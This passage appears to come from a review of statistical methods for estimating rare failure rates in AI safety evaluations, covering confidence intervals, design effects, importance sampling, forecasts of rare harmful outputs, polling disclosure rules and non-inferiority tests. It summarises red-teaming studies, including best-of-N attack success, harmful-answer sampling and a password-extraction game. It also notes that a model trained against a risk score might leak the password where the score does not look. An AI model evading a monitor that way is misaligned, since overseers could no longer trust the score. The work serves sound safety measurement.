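Statisticians disagree about which of the better methods to use. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider Clopper–Pearson too cautious. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that Wilson coverage could fall to 89% in an extreme case, with 11 observations and a true rate of 95%. It recommends the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds about two successes and two failures to the data before applying the normal formula. Agresti–Coull coverage never fell below 92.5%. For a claim that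 a failure rate is below some limit, Clopper–Pearson seems the best choice, since its coverage guarantee holds at every true rate and its extra width is small. But choosing among these methods matters much less than avoiding the normal interval.

### Groups and comparisons in small samples

Related questions make small samples harder to analyse. Bowyer and colleagues simulated groups of questions in which each group had its own success rate. Answers within a group were strongly correlated, at about 0.6 on average. In small samples, neither the ordinary standard error nor the clustered one from the previous section gave the right coverage. A clustered standard error estimates variation from group totals, so 100 questions in five groups provide only five observations. The clustered standard error also falls to zero if the model gets everything right.

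Only the interval from a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage, but the simulated data came from that same model. Groups in a real benchmark may differ in some other way, such as a few very hard passages among many easy ones. The simulation is therefore better evidence against using the clustered interval in small samples than for using the Bayesian model instead.

Comparisons between two models have similar problems. Suppose an old model fails three of 20 prompts and a new one fails none of another 20. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives a p-value of 0.23, which is weak evidence of a difference. With uniform priors, the Bayesian probability that the new model has the lower failure rate is 95%. Bowyer and colleagues found Fisher's test too cautious and Bayesian intervals well calibrated, though their priors again matched the simulation. An evaluator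 with good reason to expect similar failure rates would give a probability below 95%.

### When the normal interval is good enough

Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal interval for benchmarks with thousands of questions. They argue that the alternatives are just as easy to compute and no worse in large samples, so evaluators don't have to decide whether a sample is large enough for the normal interval. Their argument is convincing for a simple pass rate. In the earlier example of 30 failures in 1,000 trials, the normal interval is 1.9% to 4.1% and the Wilson interval is 2.1% to 4.3%, a difference that would rarely affect a decision.

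The normal method is still useful for more complicated estimates, because it applies in much the same way to scores with partial credit, differences between paired models, stratified samples and control variates. The Wilson formula covers only a single pass rate from independent trials. The Bayesian alternative for grouped or paired questions requires a model of how the answers are related, which the evaluator could get wrong.

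The normal interval can be unreliable even with many questions if nearly all the answers are the same. With 1,000 questions and a true failure rate of 0.3%, its coverage is only about 80%. About a fifth of such tests produce at most one failure, and the interval then ends below 0.3%. An evaluator should therefore check the number of failures as well as the number of questions before using the normal interval.

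### What a test without failures can establish

If a model fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3/*n* approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. With 300 trials and no failures, the upper limit is 0.99%, or about 1%. An upper limit of one in a million requires about three million trials without a failure. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval in the table splits the 5% evenly between its two ends, so its upper limit is closer to 3.7/*n*.

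A single failure raises the 95% upper limit on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and two failures raise it to about 6.3/*n*. To support a claim that the rate is below one in a million, an evaluator needs about three million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one.

A model also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is one in ten million, a tenth of the limit, it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in three million trials. To pass 95% of the time, its failure rate would have to be nearly 60 times lower than the limit. The evaluator also must not simply discard a failed test and start again. A model with a 1% failure rate has only a 5% chance of passing a 300-trial test, but about a 50% chance of passing at least one of 14 such tests.

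The limit assumes independent trials. Suppose the 300 prompts are ten variations on each of 30 requests, and the model always passes or fails all ten variations together. The test then has only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit is 9.5%.

The prompts must also represent the use that the claim describes. If one prompt in 1,000 comes from a group on which the model always fails, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of missing the group. The limit allows for that chance, but not for a test that could never have included the group, for example because the prompts were all in English or because users had not yet thought of the request.

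Unnoticed failures also weaken the claim. If a judge catches only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. False alarms do not affect the limit if someone checks every flagged answer, but a judge that wrongly flags 5% of acceptable answers would produce 150,000 false alarms to check in three million trials.

### The argument from software reliability

Engineers met this problem when software began to control aircraft. Regulators wanted fewer than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the same arithmetic, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running at once. Two 1993 papers, Ricky Butler and George Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for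 Software-Based Systems*, argued that testing alone could not establish such low rates.

Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a record without failures implies little about the future. If an evaluator starts with a uniform prior on the failure rate and sees no failures in *n* trials, the probability of no failures in the next *n* is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), or about one half when *n* is large. For example, after a million prompts without a failure, there is only about an even chance that the next million will also have none.

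Language models are easier to test than aircraft, because a short prompt takes seconds and many can run in parallel. Three million trials may be practical for a chatbot, but hardly for an agent that works on each task for hours. But models also get far more use than aircraft. If a service answers a billion prompts a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 1,000 failures a day.

The usual reply is that evaluators always know something beforehand. They may know how a system works, how similar systems have behaved and what safeguards surround it, and they can include this evidence in the prior. Suppose they are 90% sure that the failure rate is one in a million, and assign the remaining 10% to a single higher rate. They then run 10,000 trials and see no failures.

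| The worse rate | Its probability before testing | Its probability after 10,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.0005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 4.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 9.2% |

The test is strong evidence against a failure rate of one in 1,000, since at that rate it would almost certainly have produced failures, but it is almost no evidence against a rate of one in 100,000. Confidence that the rate is not one in 100,000 must come almost entirely from the prior, so the evaluators need to defend the prior as carefully as the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered relying on a prior in this way and doubted that evidence about a program's development could justify one so strong.

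Another reply is to combine safeguards. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts, and a filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000, both should fail together only once in a million prompts, assuming they fail independently. But if the filter misses one in ten of this model's harmful answers, perhaps because the same odd phrasing confuses both, the combined rate is one in 10,000. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to running several versions of a program side by side. Testing the filter directly would take about 3,000 of the model's harmful answers without a miss, and collecting that many from ordinary use would take about three million prompts.

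### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling avoids the need for millions of trials by drawing from a different distribution in which failures are common, then reducing the weight of each failure to compensate. If *p*(*x*) is the original probability of a case *x* and *q*(*x*) is its probability under the new distribution, the estimate is

(1/*n*) Σ *h*(*x*) *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

where *h*(*x*) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average provided that the new distribution can produce every kind of failure that the original can.

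Suppose failures have a probability of one in 100,000, and the new distribution makes each of them 10,000 times more likely. About 100 of 1,000 draws will then be failures, each with a weight of 1/10,000, which gives the correct estimate of one in 100,000. The relative standard error is about 9.5%, and ordinary sampling would need about 11 million draws to get the same one.

The error bar can be badly wrong if the new distribution rarely produces one kind of failure. Suppose half of the failure probability in this example comes from a second kind of failure, which the new distribution produces only once in a million draws. A sample of 1,000 draws has a 99.9% chance of containing no failures of this kind. The estimate will then be about half the true rate, but the estimated relative standard error will still be about 10%. The method remains right on average only because, once in 1,000 experiments,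 a failure of the second kind appears and makes the estimate hundreds of times too high.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a particular request. Testing only one answer per request can miss this risk. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next word, but when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, they drew answers from a version of the model altered to comply more often, then reweighted the answers to correct for the change. The results matched those of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

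This check covers only moderately rare failures. With 10,000 ordinary samples, a harmful answer with a probability of one in 1,000 appears about ten times, and the 95% interval for its probability runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, so the check does not test the smallest estimates. For the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion for one request and 0.15% for a rewording of it. This is good evidence that wording matters, but nobody has checked the smaller estimate. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and any mistakes by the judge carry over into its estimates.

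Small models allow a stricter test because they can be run enough times to measure rare outputs directly. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) used about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure how often a particular word or word fragment was the top choice of models with one, two or four layers. It then tested methods for estimating these probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these outputs even once. Importance sampling did better than extrapolating from the model's internal activations, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

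That ranking depended on a correction that evaluators could not make in practice. Many estimates were exactly zero, and the researchers' error measure is undefined at zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without the adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs because it never found an input that produced them. The best of the earlier activation methods avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest outputs.

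Parulekar and Liu's own method splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones, just as a probability of one in a million is the product of six steps with a probability of one in ten each. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered. When the error measure treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method did better than the earlier activation method on two of the three models and about as well on the third. When the measure penalised underestimates heavily, the earlier method did better because it tended to err on the high side. Before choosing an estimator, an evaluator therefore has to decide how much worse it is to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm.

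### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from prompts that come close to causing a failure. For each test prompt, they measure the probability *p* that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, which can be informative even if none of the sampled answers shows it. They convert *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and take the ten highest scores. When they plot each of these scores against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high, the ten points often lie close to a straight line. They extend the line to forecast the score of the riskiest prompt in a much larger set.

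Suppose one test prompt in 100 scores at least −2, and one in 1,000 scores at least −1.5. These scores correspond to probabilities of 0.06% and 1.1%. The line rises by 0.5 for each tenfold increase in rarity, so it predicts a probability of 6.6% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 19% for the riskiest in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts requesting dangerous information to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 such prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, some with as few as 100 test prompts, it was that close 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time.

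The average error over all sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If 72% of the errors were below one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have averaged at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. Many of these larger errors probably involved tiny probabilities, because most of the tests measured the chance of one exact answer, and the average error in the probability itself was always below 0.02. A smaller experiment counted any useful answer, and in 75% of cases the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

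The method assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the test data and that the test set includes the riskiest kinds of prompt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example in which 0.32% of prompts are especially dangerous. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, the line describes only the milder prompts and the forecast is too low.

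They designed that example to make the forecast fail, but the forecast also failed on real prompts. They took chatbot users' messages marked as toxic in a public dataset and forecast the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to make a forecast for another 2,050, and it was too low by a factor of about 60.

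However, the forecast can err in either direction. In a separate analysis of one of these models, with a similar score and larger sets of prompts, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 5,000 or 25,000. An evaluator therefore cannot correct the forecast by adding a fixed safety margin. Even if the line were perfectly straight, the forecast would vary because it depends on ten scores and because the highest value in any deployment is partly due to chance. Jones and colleagues did not give uncertainty estimates for their forecasts and list these as future work.

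Forecasts have been more accurate when the prompts stay much the same and only the number of attempts grows. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 attempts per harmful request to predict the share of requests on which at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed, assuming that success rates follow a Beta distribution across requests. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) allows a mixture of several Beta distributions and adds confidence intervals. On mathematics and science questions, its intervals for repeated success contained the value from the full data.

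Angell and colleagues predicted the highest risk among new prompts, again with good results, but their test was fairly easy. They took 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, split them at random, and used 30% to forecast the rest. Almost every request in the larger group therefore also had a rewording in the smaller one, and the larger group was only a little more than twice the size.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast accurate. They fine-tuned models on the forecast error, which reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 in a game where users try to extract a secret password. On the toxic prompts, a version of the method that changes the model as little as possible reduced it by a factor of 3.2. Training against a risk score can make the score less meaningful, since a model might learn to reveal the password later in its answer, in text the score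 does not cover. They checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer answers in a harder version of the game. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the retrained one in none. If those answers were independent, the upper limit on the leak rate would be about 0.04%, but many of them shared a password or a prompt, so the true limit is higher.

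## Reporting rules in survey research and simulation studies

A confidence interval can be badly wrong if the answers are related to one another or the sample leaves out part of the population, and readers can't detect either problem from the interval alone. Survey researchers therefore have professional rules on disclosing how they drew a sample. Statisticians who run simulation studies have similar advice, but most have not followed it.

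### What pollsters have to disclose

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) last amended its *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* in June 2026. The code lists 12 items that researchers must disclose when they release results. The table shows the items that matter most for sampling error, along with suggested equivalents for AI research, which are not part of the code.

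| Pollsters disclose | For a behavioural evaluation | For a circuit study |
|---|---|---|
| Population and the rules defining it | Situations the result should cover; exact model and settings | Kinds of prompt the circuit should explain; exact model |
| Sampling method and any groups it misses | Source of the prompts; whether the choice was random; missing uses | Templates or text collection; method of drawing prompt pairs |
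| Number of completed interviews | Numbers of scenarios, prompts and runs per prompt | Numbers of prompt pairs for finding the circuit and for testing it |
| Exact wording of questions and instructions | Full prompts, system instructions, tools and judge instructions | Both prompts in each pair; the output measure |
| Weighting, or a statement that there was none | Weight of each group of prompts | Share of each template, but no agreed target for weighting |
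| Margin of error, and whether it allows for the design effect | Confidence interval, and whether it allows for related prompts | Standard errors for patching scores, but none for the circuit itself |

Two of the entries for circuits have no real equivalent. A circuit is a set of connections, so it cannot have a margin of error, and the overlap between circuits from redrawn datasets is only a substitute. Weighting is also difficult. Pollsters adjust their samples to match known population totals, often from a census, but there is no census of prompts. A developer can weight an evaluation by its own usage records, which outside evaluators rarely have. For a circuit that should explain subject-verb agreement in general, nobody knows what share of the prompts each template should get.

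AI studies also need to report some things that polls don't. A pollster normally asks each person a question once, so the code has no item for the number of answers per respondent or their randomness. A circuit also depends on the scoring method and the cut-off, which have no obvious counterpart in a poll. The code's items on recruiting and paying participants don't apply to a language model.

AAPOR's rule for non-probability samples would be demanding for AI benchmarks. The code asks simply for a margin of error only when the survey used a probability sample, meaning that the researcher picked people from a known list and each had a known, non-zero chance of selection. A pollster who uses volunteers may report a measure of precision only with a detailed account of the statistical model behind it and of how the researchers validated its assumptions. Otherwise the report must state that the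 sample was not a probability sample, that it gives no measure of precision, and how this may affect the conclusions. Most benchmarks would fall under this stricter rule if they claimed to represent a wider population, because few consist entirely of randomly sampled questions. The rule would not affect an error bar that covers only performance on the benchmark's fixed list of questions.

The code also covers the people or programs that classify answers. If human coders analysed the content, researchers must report how many there were and whether they measured the coders' agreement. If AI analysed it, researchers must describe the AI's task and how people checked its output, or say that they don't know. An evaluator could report the same facts about an LLM judge.

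AAPOR lets researchers leave some details out of the initial report, but they must supply them within 30 days of a request. These include the number of respondents in each reported subgroup and enough information to reproduce any statistical model. AAPOR also expects researchers to share anonymised data, though they may hold it back for up to a year. Evaluators sometimes have good reasons to keep prompts private, such as the risk that developers could train a future model on them. They could still publish each prompt's scores and a label for its group, which is enough to calculate a clustered standard error.

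### How related answers reduce the sample size

The design effect of grouped questions, such as those in DROP, depends on the size of the groups and the correlation between scores within them. Suppose an evaluator draws *k* scenarios at random and collects *m* answers on each, for a total of *n* = *km* answers. Assume that each score has variance *σ*², that two scores from the same scenario have correlation *ρ*, and that scores from different scenarios are independent.

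The variance of one scenario's total score has two parts. The *m* separate scores contribute *mσ*². Each score also varies together with the *m* − 1 others, which contributes *m*(*m* − 1)*ρσ*². Adding up the *k* scenarios and dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

*k*[*mσ*² + *m*(*m* − 1)*ρσ*²]/(*km*)² = (*σ*²/*n*)[1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

A simple random sample would have variance *σ*²/*n*, so the design effect is

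1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With 400 answers from 40 scenarios of ten and a correlation of 0.11, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.11, or 1.99. The 400 answers are therefore worth about 200 independent ones. If 10% of the answers are failures, the margin of error is 4.1 percentage points either side instead of 2.9. Even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large, because it applies to every pair of answers within a group. (The MGSM mathematics problems, which had a design effect of about 3.5 with the same group size, imply a correlation of about 0.28.)

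As with repeated runs of the same questions, more answers on the same 40 scenarios would add little precision. With 100 answers per scenario, the 4,000 answers would give about as much precision as 336 independent answers. Collecting more answers per scenario could never raise that number above 40/0.11, or about 364.

With only 40 scenarios, the estimated correlation is uncertain. If the scores were normally distributed, an estimate of 0.11 would have a standard error of about 0.04, so the 400 answers could be equivalent to between about 150 and 320 independent ones. The calculation also treats the scenarios as a sample from a wider population, not as a fixed list.

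AAPOR requires pollsters to discuss whether they have adjusted the margin of error for the design effect, but not to make the adjustment. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) checked 96 polls from the 2012 US Senate elections. Only 19 reported a margin wider than the formula for a simple random sample gives, and 14 of those came from one company, YouGov. Weighting also has a design effect, because an estimate that relies heavily on a few respondents is less precise. For some leading polls, weighting should have raised the standard error by about 30%. That is a design effect of 1.69, which makes 800 interviews about as precise as a simple random sample of 470.

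### Errors outside the margin

Even a correct margin of error covers only sampling. Survey researchers use the term total survey error for the combined effect of sampling and everything else that separates a survey's result from the truth. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues list four other sources, each of which has a parallel in AI evaluation:

- Frame error: the list that supplies the sample does not match the population. A telephone poll misses people without phones, and a test set in English misses users who write in other languages.
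- Nonresponse error: the people who don't answer differ from those who do. In an agent evaluation, the runs that crash or time out may be the ones on the hardest tasks.
- Measurement error: the survey itself affects the answers, for example through the wording or order of the questions. The format of a prompt can do the same.
- Specification error: the respondent understands a question differently from the person who wrote it. A model might treat a test of its honesty as a request for fiction.

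Survey researchers can rarely measure total error because they don't know the true answer, but election polls can be checked against the results. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 state-level US elections between 1998 and 2014. They used polls from the last three weeks of each campaign so that changes of opinion would have little effect. They calculated the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference between poll and result, for the Republican share of the two-party vote. It was about 3.5 percentage points overall, roughly twice what most reported margins implied.

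| Election | Error expected from simple random sampling (points) | Actual error (points) | 95% intervals containing the result | Average size of shared bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 2.0 | 3.7 | 73% | 2.1 |
| Governor | 2.1 | 3.9 | 74% | 2.3 |
| President | 2.0 | 2.5 | 88% | 1.2 |

The last column shows the part of the error shared by polls of the same election. These polls tended to miss in the same direction, probably because pollsters have trouble reaching the same people and use similar rules to decide who is likely to vote. Across all the elections, the polls did not favour either party, so a fixed correction would not have helped. Averaging ten polls, each with a random error of 2 points, would reduce the random part to about 0.6 points and leave the shared part unchanged. Biases were also moderately correlated (0.39 to 0.50) between elections in the same state.

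The study found that total error was twice the stated margin, but this ratio depends on sample size because bias does not usually shrink as the sample grows. A reader made this point in the comments on *Survey Statistics* (2026), a blog post about the study, and one of the study's authors agreed. The figures below show this effect for a simple random sample with a bias of 2 points and true support of about 50%.

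| Respondents | Stated 95% margin (points) | Root mean square error (points) | Intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | ±3.5 | 2.7 | 80% |
| 8,000 | ±1.1 | 2.1 | 5% |
| 80,000 | ±0.3 | 2.0 | almost none |

The largest poll is the most accurate, but its margin of error is the most misleading. Morris and colleagues describe the same pattern in simulation studies, where the intervals narrow around the wrong value as the sample grows. This also happened in the earlier example of an LLM judge with many false alarms. When sampling is the smaller source of error, an evaluator gains more from checking the judge or finding missing kinds of prompt than from running more trials.

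Shirani-Mehr and colleagues recommend that pollsters include the average error of past polls in their margins of error. An AI developer could do the same, measuring its past error by comparing failure rates in pre-release tests with those it later finds in a random sample of real use. This would work only if past errors were a good guide to future ones. Polls were much more biased in the 2016 presidential election than in earlier ones, and *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017) links a sizeable part of the increase to an unusually large number of undecided voters. Similarly, a developer's past errors could be a poor guide to its error on a new kind of model.

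Bias distorts a comparison less if it affects both sides equally, as with a judge that is equally strict with every model. A poll that always overstates a candidate's support by 2 points still measures changes in support correctly.

### Monte Carlo error in simulation studies

Simulation studies, such as the one by Bowyer and colleagues, test a statistical method on many datasets generated from a known truth. The results of these studies have Monte Carlo error, which statisticians know how to calculate but have rarely reported. Koehler, Brown and Haneuse (2009) reviewed 323 articles with simulation studies from three leading statistics journals in 2007. Only eight of them (2.5%) reported Monte Carlo error, according to *simsum* (White, 2010), which describes software for calculating it.

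Morris and colleagues found much the same in a random sample of 100 articles with simulation studies from the 2015 volume of *Statistics in Medicine*. Ninety-three did not mention Monte Carlo standard errors. Of the 87 that gave the number of repetitions, only four justified it, and one of those reasons was mainly to limit computing time. The reviewers chose a sample of 100 so that no percentage in their review would have a standard error above 5 points.

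Guidelines for simulation studies recommend that researchers report a Monte Carlo standard error with each performance measure, publish their code, and choose the number of repetitions to reach a stated precision. The standard error of an estimated coverage follows the same formula as that of a failure rate, with repetitions in place of trials. To estimate coverage of 95% with a standard error of half a percentage point, a study needs 0.95 × 0.05/0.005², or 1,900 repetitions. If coverage might be as low as 50%, it needs 10,000.

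The formula requires independent repetitions, so the design effect matters here too. Bowyer and colleagues used 20,000 simulated datasets to estimate that the normal interval has 92.5% coverage with 100 questions. Treating the datasets as independent gives a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. But the simulation used 100 true success rates, with 200 datasets for each, and coverage is much worse at rates near 0 or 1. The real standard error is therefore probably several times larger.

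Without a Monte Carlo standard error, readers can mistake noise for a flaw in a method. *How to check a simulation study* (2023) describes a method that should be unbiased but appeared to have a bias of −0.094 after 100 repetitions. The standard error was 0.049, so the estimate was less than two standard errors from zero. With 1,000 repetitions, the standard error would be about 0.015, small enough to detect a real bias of that size easily. Using the same simulated datasets for every method reduces the noise in comparisons, just as testing two models on the same questions does.

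### Whether rules have changed practice

Later counts show somewhat more reporting, but they do not establish a trend. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* (Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 100 articles from 2021 and 2022 and found that 77% of the studies reported no uncertainty for their performance measures, compared with 93% in the medical statistics journal. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain this 16-point gap, which has a standard error of about 5 points. But the second review covered a different field and used a looser standard, under which even a box plot counted as reporting uncertainty. Only 8% of the psychology studies justified the number of repetitions, and 3% calculated the number they needed.

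Simulation studies often don't report failed repetitions, in which a statistical method produces no answer for a simulated dataset. These datasets are often difficult ones, so leaving them out can make the method look better than it is. *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies* (2024) found that only 23% of 482 simulation studies mentioned whether any repetitions had failed, and 14% explained how they handled the failures. Crashed runs cause the same problem in agent evaluations, so a report should state how many runs crashed and whether they counted as failures.

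Published guidance has not made good reporting normal. *Reporting Practices, Open Science Practices, and Trustworthiness of Simulation Studies in Psychology* surveyed 221 researchers about articles they had written in 2023 or 2024, several years after Morris and colleagues published their guidance. Few had reported Monte Carlo standard errors. Those who did not use guidelines said they were unaware of them, thought them unnecessary or considered them uncommon in their field. Only 35% of the researchers contacted took part, and they may report more carefully than the rest, so actual practice may be worse.

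Polling has ways to enforce its reporting rules. AAPOR can investigate alleged violations of its code. Overleaf's *Template for the AAPOR Appendix A* (2026) includes instructions, apparently from the journal *Public Opinion Quarterly*, that require every article to have an appendix with the AAPOR disclosures. According to *ABC News' polling methodology and standards* (Langer, 2025), ABC News checks surveys against its own standards, including disclosure, before using them. Authors who want to publish in the journal and pollsters who want ABC News to use their surveys therefore have a practical reason to comply that the NeurIPS checklist, which lets authors answer "no," does not provide.

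These requirements make disclosure more likely, but there is little direct evidence of how much they have changed reporting. Research Live's *Poll transparency top priority in AAPOR code revision* reports that an earlier revision of AAPOR's code added details of design effects to the required disclosures. We cannot tell from the 2012 Senate polls whether that revision helped, because Shirani-Mehr and colleagues did not make the same count for earlier years. A convincing test would apply the same coding rules to polls or articles from before and after a new requirement, and preferably also to those from similar outlets that did not adopt it.

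## What error standards safety claims should meet

An estimate is precise enough for a decision when every plausible value would lead to the same action. A developer that will release a model only if its failure rate is below 5% doesn't need to know whether the rate is 1% or 2%, but may need a lot of testing to tell 4.5% from 5.5%. How narrow an interval needs to be therefore depends on how close the estimate is to the limit.

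### A 5% limit and 12 failures in 400 trials

Suppose this developer tests a model on 400 prompts and sees 12 failures, a rate of 3%. To claim that the true rate is below 5%, the evaluator needs only an upper limit, so a one-sided 95% interval is appropriate. This replaces 1.96 with 1.645 in the Wilson formula. The upper limit is about 4.75%, so the model passes. The more conservative Clopper–Pearson method gives 4.8%, so the model still passes.

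The result passes the Wilson test narrowly. To pass, the observed rate must be at least 1.645 standard errors below the limit, with the standard error calculated at the limit. With 400 trials that distance is 1.8 percentage points, so the observed rate can be at most 3.2%. A thirteenth failure would have raised it to 3.25%, and the result would have failed.

Now suppose that the 400 prompts are ten variations on each of 40 scenarios, and that related answers produce a design effect of 2. The test is then only as precise as 200 independent trials, so the upper limit rises to about 5.7% and the 12 failures no longer support the claim. Any design effect above about 1.25 would have the same result. With groups of ten, a correlation of 0.03 between answers to the same scenario is enough to exceed that threshold, and the MGSM mathematics problems implied a correlation of about 0.28.

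A model that misses the standard may still have a failure rate below 5%. With the design effect, the 90% interval runs from 1.6% to 5.7%, which includes rates that would justify release and rates that would not. The developer can add a safeguard, hold the model back or test more scenarios. If the observed rate stayed at 3%, about 65 scenarios of ten prompts each would be enough to meet the standard. The evaluator should plan any second round before running the first, because extra chances to pass make a wrong pass more likely. If 60 of the 400 trials had failed, the 95% interval would run from 11% to 21% even with the design effect, and more testing would waste money.

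A good model can also fail a test because the test is too small. If the true failure rate is 3%, the chance of seeing 12 or fewer failures in 400 independent trials is only 58%. For an 80% chance of passing, the evaluator needs about 630 trials, and for a 90% chance, about 830. This calculation is worth doing before the test, while the developer can still change the number of trials.

### When a new model is "not significantly worse"

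Developers often want to claim that a new model is at least as safe as the last one. Suppose the old model fails 12 of 400 prompts and the new one fails 18 of another 400. The difference of 1.5 percentage points has a standard error of 1.3 points and a p-value of about 0.26, so it is not statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of 1.1 points to an increase of 4.1, so the data are compatible with both a slight improvement and a failure rate that has more than doubled.

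A significance test assumes there is no difference and checks whether the data are inconsistent with that assumption. This gives careless evaluators an advantage, because a smaller test is less likely to detect a real difference. With 400 prompts per model, a test at the usual 5% level would miss a real increase from 3% to 5% about 70% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 1,500 prompts per model.

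Medical researchers deal with this with a non-inferiority test. Before collecting data, they choose a margin, the largest deterioration they would accept. They claim that the new treatment is no worse only if the upper confidence limit for the deterioration is below that margin. In the example, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 3.7 points, so the new model would fail with a margin of one point. Under this test, having too little data makes the claim harder to support instead of easier.

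The cost is a much larger test. If both models really fail 3% of the time, a test with 400 prompts each has only about a 21% chance of showing that the new one is within one point of the old. An 80% chance requires about 3,600 prompts per model:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.03 × 0.97/0.01²

Here 1.645 sets the 5% risk of wrongly accepting a model that is exactly one point worse, and 0.842 sets the 80% chance of accepting one that is equally safe. Giving both models the same prompts would halve the required sample size if their results had a correlation of 0.5. Widening the margin to two points would, on its own, cut the sample size to a quarter, which creates a strong temptation to choose the margin after seeing the results.

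The margin must be based on the harm that the extra failures would do, and every model must be compared with the same reference model or with an absolute limit. If each release is instead compared with the one before and may be one point worse, five releases can add up to a five-point decline without any of them failing the test.

### Many tests and the best of several versions

When a safety evaluation covers many kinds of harm, whether the evaluator should correct for the number of tests depends on the claim. Suppose there are 20 categories, each with its own 400 prompts and a 5% limit on the failure rate, and the developer will release the model only if it passes all 20 tests. A model that is over the limit in any category has less than a 4% chance of passing that category's test, so no correction is necessary. The problem is that a model well under the limit in every category may still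 fail a test. If its true failure rate is 2% in every category, it passes each test 94% of the time, but it passes all 20 only 28% of the time if the results are independent. Using more prompts in each category would make such a model more likely to pass.

The situation is different if the evaluator searches the 20 categories for an improvement to announce. Even if nothing has changed, there is about a 40% chance that at least one category will show a significant improvement at the 5% level, and a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant change in either direction. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% here and reduces the 64% chance to about 5%. Alternatively, the evaluator can name one main result in advance and call everything else exploratory.

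Correcting for multiple comparisons is less attractive when the evaluator is looking for danger, because a stricter significance level makes a real deterioration easier to miss. It seems better to keep the ordinary level for warnings, accept that some will be false, and retest the flagged categories with new prompts.

Choosing the best of several versions causes a similar error. Suppose a developer tries ten system prompts, each with a true failure rate of 5%, on separate sets of 400 test prompts. The lowest of the ten observed rates will average about 3.4%, and there is a 30% chance that at least one version will pass the 5% limit. The winner's good result is mostly luck, but testing it alone on fresh prompts gives a result free of this bias.

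Reporting the best of several runs inflates capability scores in the same way. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, as it often was for coding agents, the best of five runs will average 1.7 points above the agent's mean. Sometimes the best attempt is the right measure, since someone trying to misuse a model can also try five times. The evaluator then has to label the result as the best of five and compare it only with other best-of-five results.

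### What official and proposed standards require

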